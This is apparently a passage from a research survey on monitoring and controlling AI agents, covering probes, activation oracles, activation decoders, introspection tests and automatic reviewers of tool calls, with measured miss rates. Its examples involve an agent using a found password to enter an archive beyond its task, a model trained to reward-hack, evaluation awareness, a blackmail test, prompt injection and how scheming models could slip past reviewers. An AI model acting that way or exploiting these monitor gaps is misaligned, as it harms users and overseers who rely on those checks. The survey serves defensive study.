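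Their main example of falling computing overhead is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are models that block harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version required 23.7% more computation, and the new one requires roughly 1% more.

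Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four versions. The table sets the cost of the older system at 100.

| System | Relative cost | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as first stage | 3.5 | 0.050% |

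Much of the reduction in compute came before the probe was added. The drop from 150 to 27.8 came from a cascade, newer models and more efficient software, and the updated second-stage classifier alone reduced compute by a factor of three.

In the cascade of two language models, the first stage read everything and accounted for about 77% of the cost. Replacing it with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run, leaves 23%. The probe also sent only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, compared with about 10% before, which nearly halves the remaining cost: 27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55 ≈ 3.5. Operators can estimate their own savings the same way, because the savings depend almost entirely on what the second stage costs and how often the probe sends traffic to it.

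The 1% figure also depends on the model the classifiers protect. Anthropic calculated it for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. The same second stage would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a small model.

The probe itself reads every layer of the protected model, which worked better than reading only some. Its training had to solve a problem of timing. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token, and a harmful exchange may begin with an innocent question. If training punished the probe for treating that opening as harmless, the probe would become suspicious of ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to tokens where the probe was already most confident of harm. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training. In live use, the system keeps a running average, which requires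 storing only one number:

sₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)sₜ₋₁

Here zₜ is the newest token's score and α sets how quickly the average responds to it.

The probe cascade ran in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, scoring live traffic without affecting the answers. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Out of every 10 million queries, the probe would pass about 550,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse about 5,000.

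Anthropic presents the 0.05% as the refusal rate for harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the paper, however, it is the share of all queries that the system flagged, some of which may have been harmful, so false alarms affected at most 0.05% of traffic. The probe mainly reduced compute and doesn't account for most of the drop in refusals. In the table above, the older type of system already refused only 0.073% of queries, and the two-model cascade refused slightly fewer than the version with the probe. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe by itself, it flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

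The probe also seems to make different mistakes from a separate classifier. In an offline test, their scores correlated less than those of two separate classifiers did. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's therefore helped more than averaging two language models, which is encouraging given Kohli's finding that nine language models were equivalent to only about two independent voters. The number of harmful exchanges the cascade missed during the month of live traffic is unknown, because nobody had labelled the exchanges it let through.

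### The same probe under different serving settings

An operator normally trains a probe once and runs it for months on a busy server. The server groups requests into batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because the processor rounds each result, a different order gives slightly different activations. Lower-precision number formats round more coarsely.

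Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested whether batch size and number format affect probe results. He trained 768 probes on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each probe under one setting, then ran them with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in up to three number formats. The tasks were easy, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones and spotting spam.

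At the end of the prompt, 0.076% of the probe's verdicts differed between two settings. By the 20th generated token, 2.8% differed, mostly because the two runs had produced different text. Tiny rounding differences sometimes changed which token the model chose, and the text diverged from there. Where the runs had produced matching tokens, only 0.15% of verdicts differed, compared with 12.9% where they hadn't.

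At the 20th token, about 276 of every 10,000 of the probe's verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by the equivalent of only 31 verdicts because new mistakes and new correct answers largely cancelled out. This is fine for an operator who wants a stable average, but less so for one who has to explain why the probe flagged a particular run one day and cleared the same task the next.

Khatri suggests using software that gives the same result at any batch size, or feeding the finished text back through the model in a fixed way before scoring it. Full 32-bit precision also worked in his tests, where changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts, but it takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. The simplest precaution is to save the score and the server's settings at the time of the run, so nobody has to reproduce them later.

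One combination, Gemma-3-4B in the 16-bit format fp16, failed outright because the model's activations grew too large for the format to represent and most became invalid. A monitoring system should raise an error when this happens, since a missing score could otherwise look like a harmless one.

These results probably understate the problem for safety monitoring, because real servers use larger and more varied batches, and a probe for a rare, subtle property would have more cases close to its threshold.

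### Moving a probe to a new model

Upgrading the model causes a much bigger change than adjusting the server. Each model arranges its activations differently, so a probe's old weights no longer apply. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and produce activation vectors of the same length, but ordinary probes did no better than chance when Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved them from one model to the other in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*.

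Their solution is to describe each text by how it relates to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Every model reads the same 300 or 600 anchors once. For a new text x, the system then measures the angle between the model's activations for x and its activations for each anchor aᵢ:

rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

Here g joins the activations from all layers into one long list. The probe's input is the angles, not the activations themselves. If two models place a text close to the fifth anchor and far from the ninth, the same probe weights can work for both.

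The moved probes worked fairly well on average, keeping at least 85% of the original probes' AUROC above chance for each type of task. Keeping 85% would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.84. When the probes had to predict whether a separate safety classifier would call the model's answer unsafe, AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.86 on one dataset and from 0.88 to 0.84 on another. The losses were larger at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%, which is closer to what an operator would experience.

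The average obscures some serious failures. A probe that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem scored 0.52, close to chance, when Bakker and Louizos transferred it to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.79, so the model's activations contained the information but the transferred probe did not pick it up. On one of the safety datasets, transfer to the same model gave a score of 0.58, though that estimate is rough because very few of the model's answers were unsafe.

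Anchored probes also held up better than ordinary ones when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two models after training the probes. An operator could therefore use anchors to keep some monitoring in place on the day of an upgrade. But the operator can't tell from the moved probe's output alone that it has stopped working, and still needs some labelled runs from the new model to check it.

### Topic, risky situation and intent

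A probe's training labels determine what it learns, and its name can imply more than those labels support. Topic labels mark what the text is about, such as passwords or chemistry, while risk labels mark situations where a mistake or misuse could do serious harm. Neither identifies the system's intent. In the invoice run, a topic probe might react to any login, and a risk probe to a login for a sensitive archive. Either probe could give the same score to an agent looking for one statement and an agent collecting procurement data.

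McKenzie and colleagues tested for risky situations. Anthropic's probe is meant to detect harmful content in a conversation, whoever is responsible for it. Khatri used simple text classification tasks.

The Gemini probes come closer to detecting intent, but the intent is the user's rather than the model's. Google's test set included harmless security questions that closely resemble harmful ones, such as requests to explain a famous data breach. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of these harmless questions and missed 8.6% of short harmful requests. A probe that detected only the topic of cybersecurity couldn't have separated the two groups so well.

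Bakker and Louizos also tested whether a probe could predict the model's own behaviour. Just before a model answered a multiple-choice question, the probe predicted which option the model would pick, with an AUROC above 0.99. This meets part of the definition of intent, because it predicts what the system does next. But the prediction covers only one step, and the model may already have made that choice, while an agent's aim can extend over hundreds of steps.

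Other researchers have trained probes to detect deception itself. McKenzie and colleagues cite one such study as showing reliable detection across varied datasets, but they list probes for scheming as future work. The difficulty with labels that Smith and colleagues describe also applies here.

A fair test for the invoice agent would need pairs of runs with the same login and the same steps so far, but different aims. The operator could create them by telling one copy of the agent to find the Harlow statement and another to collect whatever it can. But a probe might then score perfectly just by detecting which instruction was in the prompt. To rule that out, the operator would have to test the probe on runs where the agent adopted the second aim without being told to, and would need a way other than the probe to identify those runs.

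## Controlled experiments on explanations in words

A probe gives the operator a number for one property, and someone has to choose that property and label examples of it beforehand. Other tools produce words, so they could reveal something nobody had thought to label. Some translate a model's activations into text. The operator can also ask the model itself. Either way, the explanation may read well and be false, and a false explanation can be more persuasive than a false score because it includes a reason.

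### Asking a second model about the activations

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about the original model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for three open models and for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each saved activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each saved vector v to the oracle's own activations h at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

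h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary text.

The oracle is trained on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the original model is instructed to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about that model's behaviour. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

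Karvonen and colleagues checked the oracle's answers using models with planted secrets. One group of models gives hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without ever using it. The oracle receives the activations from a prompt that doesn't contain the word and is asked what the word is. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. On another kind of secret, an encoded instruction in the prompt of Llama-3.3-70B, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

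These are improvements, but the oracle is still wrong in 79% of guessing games, so it needs a way to indicate doubt. It was not trained to express uncertainty, and it often answers even when its confidence is low. On one of the three kinds of secret, it also did worse than a method that uses only text. The best text-only method was to have the model continue a user message that begins "The secret is", so it makes sense to try that first.

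### Checking that the answer came from the activations

Suppose the invoice operator asks an oracle why the agent is composing a login request. The oracle may recover from the activations that the text mentions a missing statement and an old script, then infer a reason from those details as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion. The answer could be correct but add no information beyond the trace.

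The guessing game guards against it because the secret word isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The Claude oracle reached 35%.

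Another check is to give a model the same question and the full text, without the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last token's activations. With activations from the last 50 tokens, it scored 2.10, better than the text-only answers. The activations seem to have contributed something, though 2.10 is still a low score.

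Bauer and colleagues then retrained the oracle on better questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split chains of thought in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. With this and other changes, the oracle's chance-adjusted score on their own benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44. The new oracle is less vague, but it still often invents details.

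Asking the oracle the same question several times catches many of its invented answers. In the guessing game, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time when the oracle received just one token's activations, which suits this task better than the whole prompt. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers to each question and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. Out of 1,000 questions, this would leave 194 answers, about 183 of them right. The operator would get about 11 wrong answers instead of 534, but no answer to about four in five questions.

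Repetition doesn't help if the oracle makes the same mistake every time. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one test for flattery, this gave an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance, but Bauer and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 by comparing the scores for "Yes" and "No". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) guards against a similar bias by asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asking again with the options reversed, and averaging the results.

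An oracle can also fail to mention something that the activations represent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations represent from what the oracle can put into words, and describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles given further training. An operator who asks about unauthorised access and gets a "No" should check that the oracle can answer "Yes" in a case where such access is known to be present before relying on that answer.

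### Descriptions without a question

An oracle asked whether the invoice agent is collecting procurement data can draw a plausible answer from the question itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a decoder that receives one activation vector and no question.

They use two copies of the model. The first turns an activation h into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the rebuilt version ĥ matches the original, the larger the reward for the description. They measure the match as the fraction of variance explained:

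FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description is no more useful than guessing the mean. The reward does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To make the descriptions readable from the start, the team first trains both copies on summaries written by Claude, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

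In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned compromising information about an engineer who was going to shut it down, but did not blackmail him. Its written reasoning didn't mention that the situation might be a test, but the decoder's description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Researchers can't directly check whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make that belief more or less likely. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, used a decoder to describe the model's activations at each token, and counted the transcript as aware if any description mentioned being in a test. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the count fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests. The count also rose when they pushed the activations towards a representation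 of being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

These results are better suited to comparing conditions than to judging single runs. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts counted as showing evaluation awareness, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the decoder had probably picked up the topic. In the blackmail test, the decoder's descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own text did. Even tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion produced descriptions that didn't mention it.

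Another case shows how the timing of a description can matter for judging intent. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The decoder's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, supported part of this account. It found that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool. A reviewer who had read only the description at the answer could easily have reported that the model lied.

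### A good reconstruction can come from a false description

The decoder often invents details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 version, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were accurate, compared with 28% of those naming a person or thing and 24% of those about finer details. These claims are about the input, so a reader can check them. Claims about the model's reasoning could be wrong at least as often, and nobody can check them the same way.

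Rebuilding the activation was supposed to limit this, because a false claim shouldn't help the second copy rebuild it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for that idea. On average, deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to test whether an individual claim was true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. The experiment compared a decoder trained in the normal way with one first trained on deliberately false summaries. By the end of training, the FVE was 0.70 for the normal decoder and 0.68 for the other, but a Claude model judged only 0.7% of the second decoder's claims accurate. It judged 7.6% of the normal decoder's claims accurate, down from 21% before the reconstruction training began.

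This is probably because both decoders still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that part of the description matters most for reconstruction. The rest may also have hinted at the theme. Anthropic's decoder makes far more accurate claims than these small ones, so the result may not fully apply to it. Even so, an operator can't treat a high reconstruction score as evidence that a description is true.

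Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more often true. They also test some descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet with "rabbit", and the decoder's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse instead, had the second copy turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly. A successful edit is good evidence that the model was using what the description named, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the model may have stored the plan at another layer.

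The choice of layer also affected an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. An automated investigator found this hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the decoder and in less than 3% without it. The decoder read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located the relevant concept. When a decoder read a later layer instead, its output mentioned some of the model's odd habits but never the motive. An operator investigating an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to choose.

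### Words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid invented sentences by producing only a ranked list of words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has no labels and no training. It calculates how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ would change the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

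J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

scores = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W is the model's last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that depend on a single context.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8 without naming the animal, but "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers. To check that the model was using this concept, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations corresponding to "spider" with the part corresponding to "ant", and the answer became 6. Across 50 such questions, a swap changed the top answer as predicted in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

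Those percentages measure how often an intervention worked, so the remaining 30% isn't the lens's error rate. Some interventions may have failed because the concept was only weakly present, and others because one word doesn't capture it. The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the network is mostly noise.

A word can also appear in the lens without affecting what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or an author who wrote in it, but when the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. An instruction to ignore a concept can also put it in the lens. If the invoice agent's instructions say not to enter the archive, "archive" may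 appear in the lens from the start.

The reverse case, in which the model uses information that the lens does not show, matters more for safety. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it used the number of characters per line to decide where to break, but numbers appeared in the lens only when a question required the model to report the count. So a behaviour that has become automatic may leave no words in the lens. If the invoice agent had picked up a habit of trying every login it finds, the lens might show nothing unusual as the agent entered the archive, while a deliberate plan would be more likely to appear. That prediction is untested for agents, but the lens did show "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code.

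### Asking the model what it did

An operator can also question the model after the run. OpenAI tested this in its study of monitorability on four of its reasoning models, from o3-mini to GPT-5 Thinking. It kept the original prompt, chain of thought and answer in place and added a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" A monitor then read the model's reply as well as the original run.

The extra question made the models easier to monitor, especially when their original reasoning was short, and asking it repeatedly helped more. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought, and the improvement was smaller when the monitor received only the new answer. OpenAI concludes that the models aren't forthcoming in their answers to the user but reveal more in their reasoning. The method is likely to help less than OpenAI's full result suggests when operators can't read that reasoning.

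OpenAI calls these results preliminary because it tried only a few questions. Better wording also wouldn't stop a model that rereads its run from working out a plausible reason that played no part at the time, as an outside reader might. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer their decoder because it receives a single activation and so has less material for constructing a new explanation. They add that follow-up questions depend on the model being honest.

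In its work on confessions, OpenAI trains a model to describe its own conduct honestly in a separate report. OpenAI considers follow-up questions similar in spirit and was still comparing the two methods in December 2025. An operator can ask any model a follow-up question, but confessions depend on the developer's training. That training needs cases where someone knows what the model did, so it is easier to teach a model to confess to a skipped test than to a concealed aim.

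### Can a model notice its own activations?

Honesty is of limited use if a model has no access to the reasons for its behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that Anthropic began in 2025 to test whether models have access to their internal states. The researchers told a model that they might insert a "thought" into its activations. On some trials they added the activation pattern for a concept, and on control trials they added nothing. They then asked the model whether it noticed anything. Because they knew what they had added, they could check the model's report against it.

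Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the insertion and named the concept. In one trial the concept was "all caps", and the model mentioned an injected thought immediately, before it had written anything it could have inferred the answer from. It also described the thought as overly intense. The paper warns that this description may be an embellishment prompted by the question, so one report can contain both a correct detection and an invented detail.

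Control trials are essential because, without them, a model that always claims to notice something would appear to detect every insertion. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model half the trials are controls. It also gives separate scores for detecting an inserted thought and for naming it correctly.

Gurnee and colleagues later found where some of these reports come from. Without inserting a thought, they made the model begin its reply by claiming to have detected one. The most likely next word was "elephant", which had already ranked near the top of the lens's output while the model read the question. When they inserted the lens's pattern for another word, such as "lightning", the model reported that word in most trials.

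They then split each concept's activation pattern into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance but produced nearly all the correct reports. Models therefore seem able to report on only a small part of their activations. Naming an inserted word is much easier than explaining a choice, and these experiments didn't test whether a model could say why it had used a login.

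### Cost, access and use during a run

So far, researchers have tested all of these methods only offline, on staged prompts or finished transcripts. Some tests were close to practical use, since Anthropic ran its decoder in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

| Method | Access needed | Cost of use | Offline tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Model weights and activations | One short answer per question, after 10 to 90 GPU-hours of training | Models with planted secrets |
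| Decoder without a question | Model weights and activations | Hundreds of tokens per activation, after training two copies of the model | Safety tests, audits and saved conversations |
| Jacobian lens | Model weights and activations | A small calculation per activation | Mostly short prompts to Claude models |
| Follow-up question | Any API, plus the chain of thought for the full gain | Rereading the run and writing a reply | OpenAI's monitorability suite |

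The lens looks the most practical to use during a run. Checking the activations for one chosen word takes about as much arithmetic as a linear probe and needs no labelled examples. An operator of an open model could check the activations at every token for a few words such as "secretly", but would first have to measure how often those words appear in harmless runs.

Anthropic considers its decoder impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. The invoice agent had read 18,655 tokens before its login, and describing each one in 300 tokens would mean generating about 5.6 million tokens. Describing only the last 50 would take 15,000, which is reasonable when investigating a run that another monitor has flagged.

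An operator can easily ask a follow-up question before a risky action, but reading the question may change how the agent behaves. To avoid this, the invoice operator could pause the run before the login, put the question to a copy of the conversation, and delete the copy afterwards. If the copy replied that it was about to use a login from an old script to look for the Harlow statement, the operator could check the login against the trace and the list of permitted systems. To test the stated purpose, the operator would still need to rerun the task with the statement in the folder.

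## Controlled experiments on intervening during a run

An operator can act on a monitor's warning in several ways, such as pausing a run before a risky login. The table lists them roughly in the order they take effect, from before the model reads a request to after an agent has acted.

| Intervention | Typical trigger | What is lost | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or rewrite the request | A classifier flags the user's message | The request, or its original wording | Earlier answers and actions |
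| Steer activations | A probe's score crosses a threshold | What the model would otherwise have computed | Text already written, actions already taken |
| Stop an answer partway | A running score rises as the model writes | The rest of the answer | The part the user has already read |
| Hold a tool call for approval | The call crosses a boundary the operator set | Time, and the step itself if the reviewer says no | Earlier calls that ran |
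| Hand the task to another model | A flag on the topic or on the first model's conduct | The first model's activations and hidden reasoning | Anything the first model did |
| Pause the session | Several suspicious steps | Time, and connections that expire | Jobs the agent has started elsewhere |
| Revoke credentials | The agent uses a login outside its task | Access, including for harmless work with the same login | Copies of data the agent has made |
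| Terminate the run | A serious flag or repeated denials | Unfinished work and anything held only in memory | Changes already made, even half-finished ones |
| Roll back | Someone finds harm in the agent's changes | Good changes made since the snapshot | Anything that left the system covered by the snapshot |

In the invoice run, holding the login at 09:16:05 would have kept the agent out of the archive. Changing the archive's password at 09:16:10 would have come a second after the download and might also have broken the old script. Handing the task to another model may be only a partial fresh start, because the second model usually reads the first one's transcript, including any bad plan in it.

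### Automatic review of tool calls

Coding agents used to stop and ask the user before most risky actions. OpenAI and Anthropic now let a second model answer instead, partly because people who see many of these prompts start approving them without reading them closely.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex handled approval requests as of May 2026. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without review. It must request approval to do anything more, such as use the network or edit a file elsewhere. Codex sends the request to a reviewer, a second Codex agent with a narrower job. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and outputs, and the exact action, but not the hidden chain of thought. It then approves or denies the action and gives a reason. It can approve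 low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised.

After a denial, Codex instructs the agent to find a materially safer method or ask the user, and not to pursue the same result through a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again.

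Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system for its coding agent, Claude Code. The program first applies the user's allow and deny rules, but suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Most file reads, and edits inside the project, then go ahead without review. Nearly everything else goes to a two-stage classifier. In the first stage, a model is instructed to lean towards blocking and answers with a single token, "block" or "allow". If it answers "block", the same model gets the same material in the second stage and can reason before deciding.

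Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the outputs of its tools. The agent's text might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and a tool's output might contain instructions planted by an attacker (a prompt injection). A separate probe scans tool outputs for such instructions before the agent reads them. When Anthropic gave the classifier everything, it did worse on a test of actions that exceeded the user's request. With the restriction, however, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to delete or made it up.

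Both systems would probably have let the invoice agent read the old script's settings file. At the login, Codex's reviewer could have seen that the password came from that file. Anthropic's classifier couldn't, but it could have seen that nobody had asked the agent to enter the archive. If the operator had given the sandbox access to the whole company network, Codex might not have reviewed the login at all.

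Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. In March 2026, it terminated runs that reached either limit with no user to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now only refuses the action, and the agent keeps working.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026 and more in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report the figures for auto-review in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

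| Reviewer | Dangerous cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% |
| Auto mode, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August | Dangerous commands planted in 1,053 test sessions | 11% |
| Auto mode, August | Synthetic attacks by outside testers, after improvements | 7% |
| Auto-review, April | Synthetic actions that exceeded the request | 9.7% |
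| Auto-review, April | Synthetic prompt injections of three types | 0.7% |

The 17% is probably the most realistic of these figures, because the cases come from real sessions by Anthropic employees. But it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also include only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so the figure doesn't cover dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

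Auto mode mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. The first stage alone would have mistakenly blocked 8.5% but missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions, which is the usual trade-off in a cascade. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, the full system would raise about 48 false alarms for each dangerous call it caught. But nobody has to read these alerts, and after a false one the agent usually only has to retry.

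Auto-review denied 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Most actions never leave the sandbox, so these denials are only 0.07% of all actions. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, an agent takes 10,000 actions and makes 720 requests. The reviewer denies seven, and the agent finds a safer way to continue after four of those and stops to ask the user about the other three. Some of the denials may be correct, since users also approve things they shouldn't. The rates for the two products aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers see different shares of the agent's actions and each company built its own tests.

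In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this with better instructions, but the drawbacks of each attempt outweighed the benefits.

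More context did help the classifier catch deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and Apollo tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks it would previously have missed, and missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes attacks Anthropic had used to make the changes, so the results on unseen attacks are better evidence.

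Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 prompt injections, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test could show very little about how much auto mode helped. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, auto-review cut the success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

Attackers who target auto mode itself may succeed much more often. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works 80% of the time.

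Both reviewers mainly check whether an action is safe and fits what the user asked for, and neither is designed to establish what the agent is working toward. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on auto-review to stop a scheming model, which could write a harmless-looking request or cause damage inside the sandbox, where auto-review doesn't check actions.

### Running a command before approving it

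A reviewer can also misjudge a command because its text doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command reads.

Caper runs an agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment where the agent works, and runs the command there with the network switched off. It then summarizes what the command did in a short report of changed files, attempted connections, secrets read and text produced. A separate model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was blocked. The agent never sees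 the output of a blocked command, so it can't learn a password that the command printed.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks for something ordinary, but the tool that does it also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a matching version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Safeguard | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
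|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 17.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode with a different classifier model | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Agent can undo its changes afterwards | 35.3% | 22.5% | n/a |
| Caper's approver without the report | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Caper's approver with predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the auto mode row doesn't measure Anthropic's product as users get it. When they put Caper inside Claude Code with the same two models, harm fell to 6.9%, so observing the effects accounted for most of the difference. The harm in these tasks is deliberately hidden from anyone reading the command. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, the gap was much smaller, with harm in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode and 10.0% with Caper in its place.

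Predicting what the command would do prevented slightly more harm than observing it, but the approver's uncertainty remained so high that it also blocked most of the harmless twins. A good report also doesn't make up for a poor approver. With a weaker model in that role, the report cut the share of harmless twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The results for undoing changes come from YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent a summary of what each command changed and lets it revert. The agent reverted something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and about three of those 66 ended in harm. Of the 36 runs in which it never reverted, 33 ended in harm. Rollback therefore worked well when the agent used it, but the agent that had run the command also decided whether to undo it.

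On SABER, YoloFS ended with slightly more harm than having no safeguard, 21.2% compared with 19.7%. Wu and colleagues explain that nobody can recall a password once the agent has sent it. That explains why undoing didn't help, but not why it would increase harm. YoloFS may not have caused the difference, which is only about ten tasks. Each system ran each task once, and YoloFS ran inside Claude Code while the comparison agent didn't.

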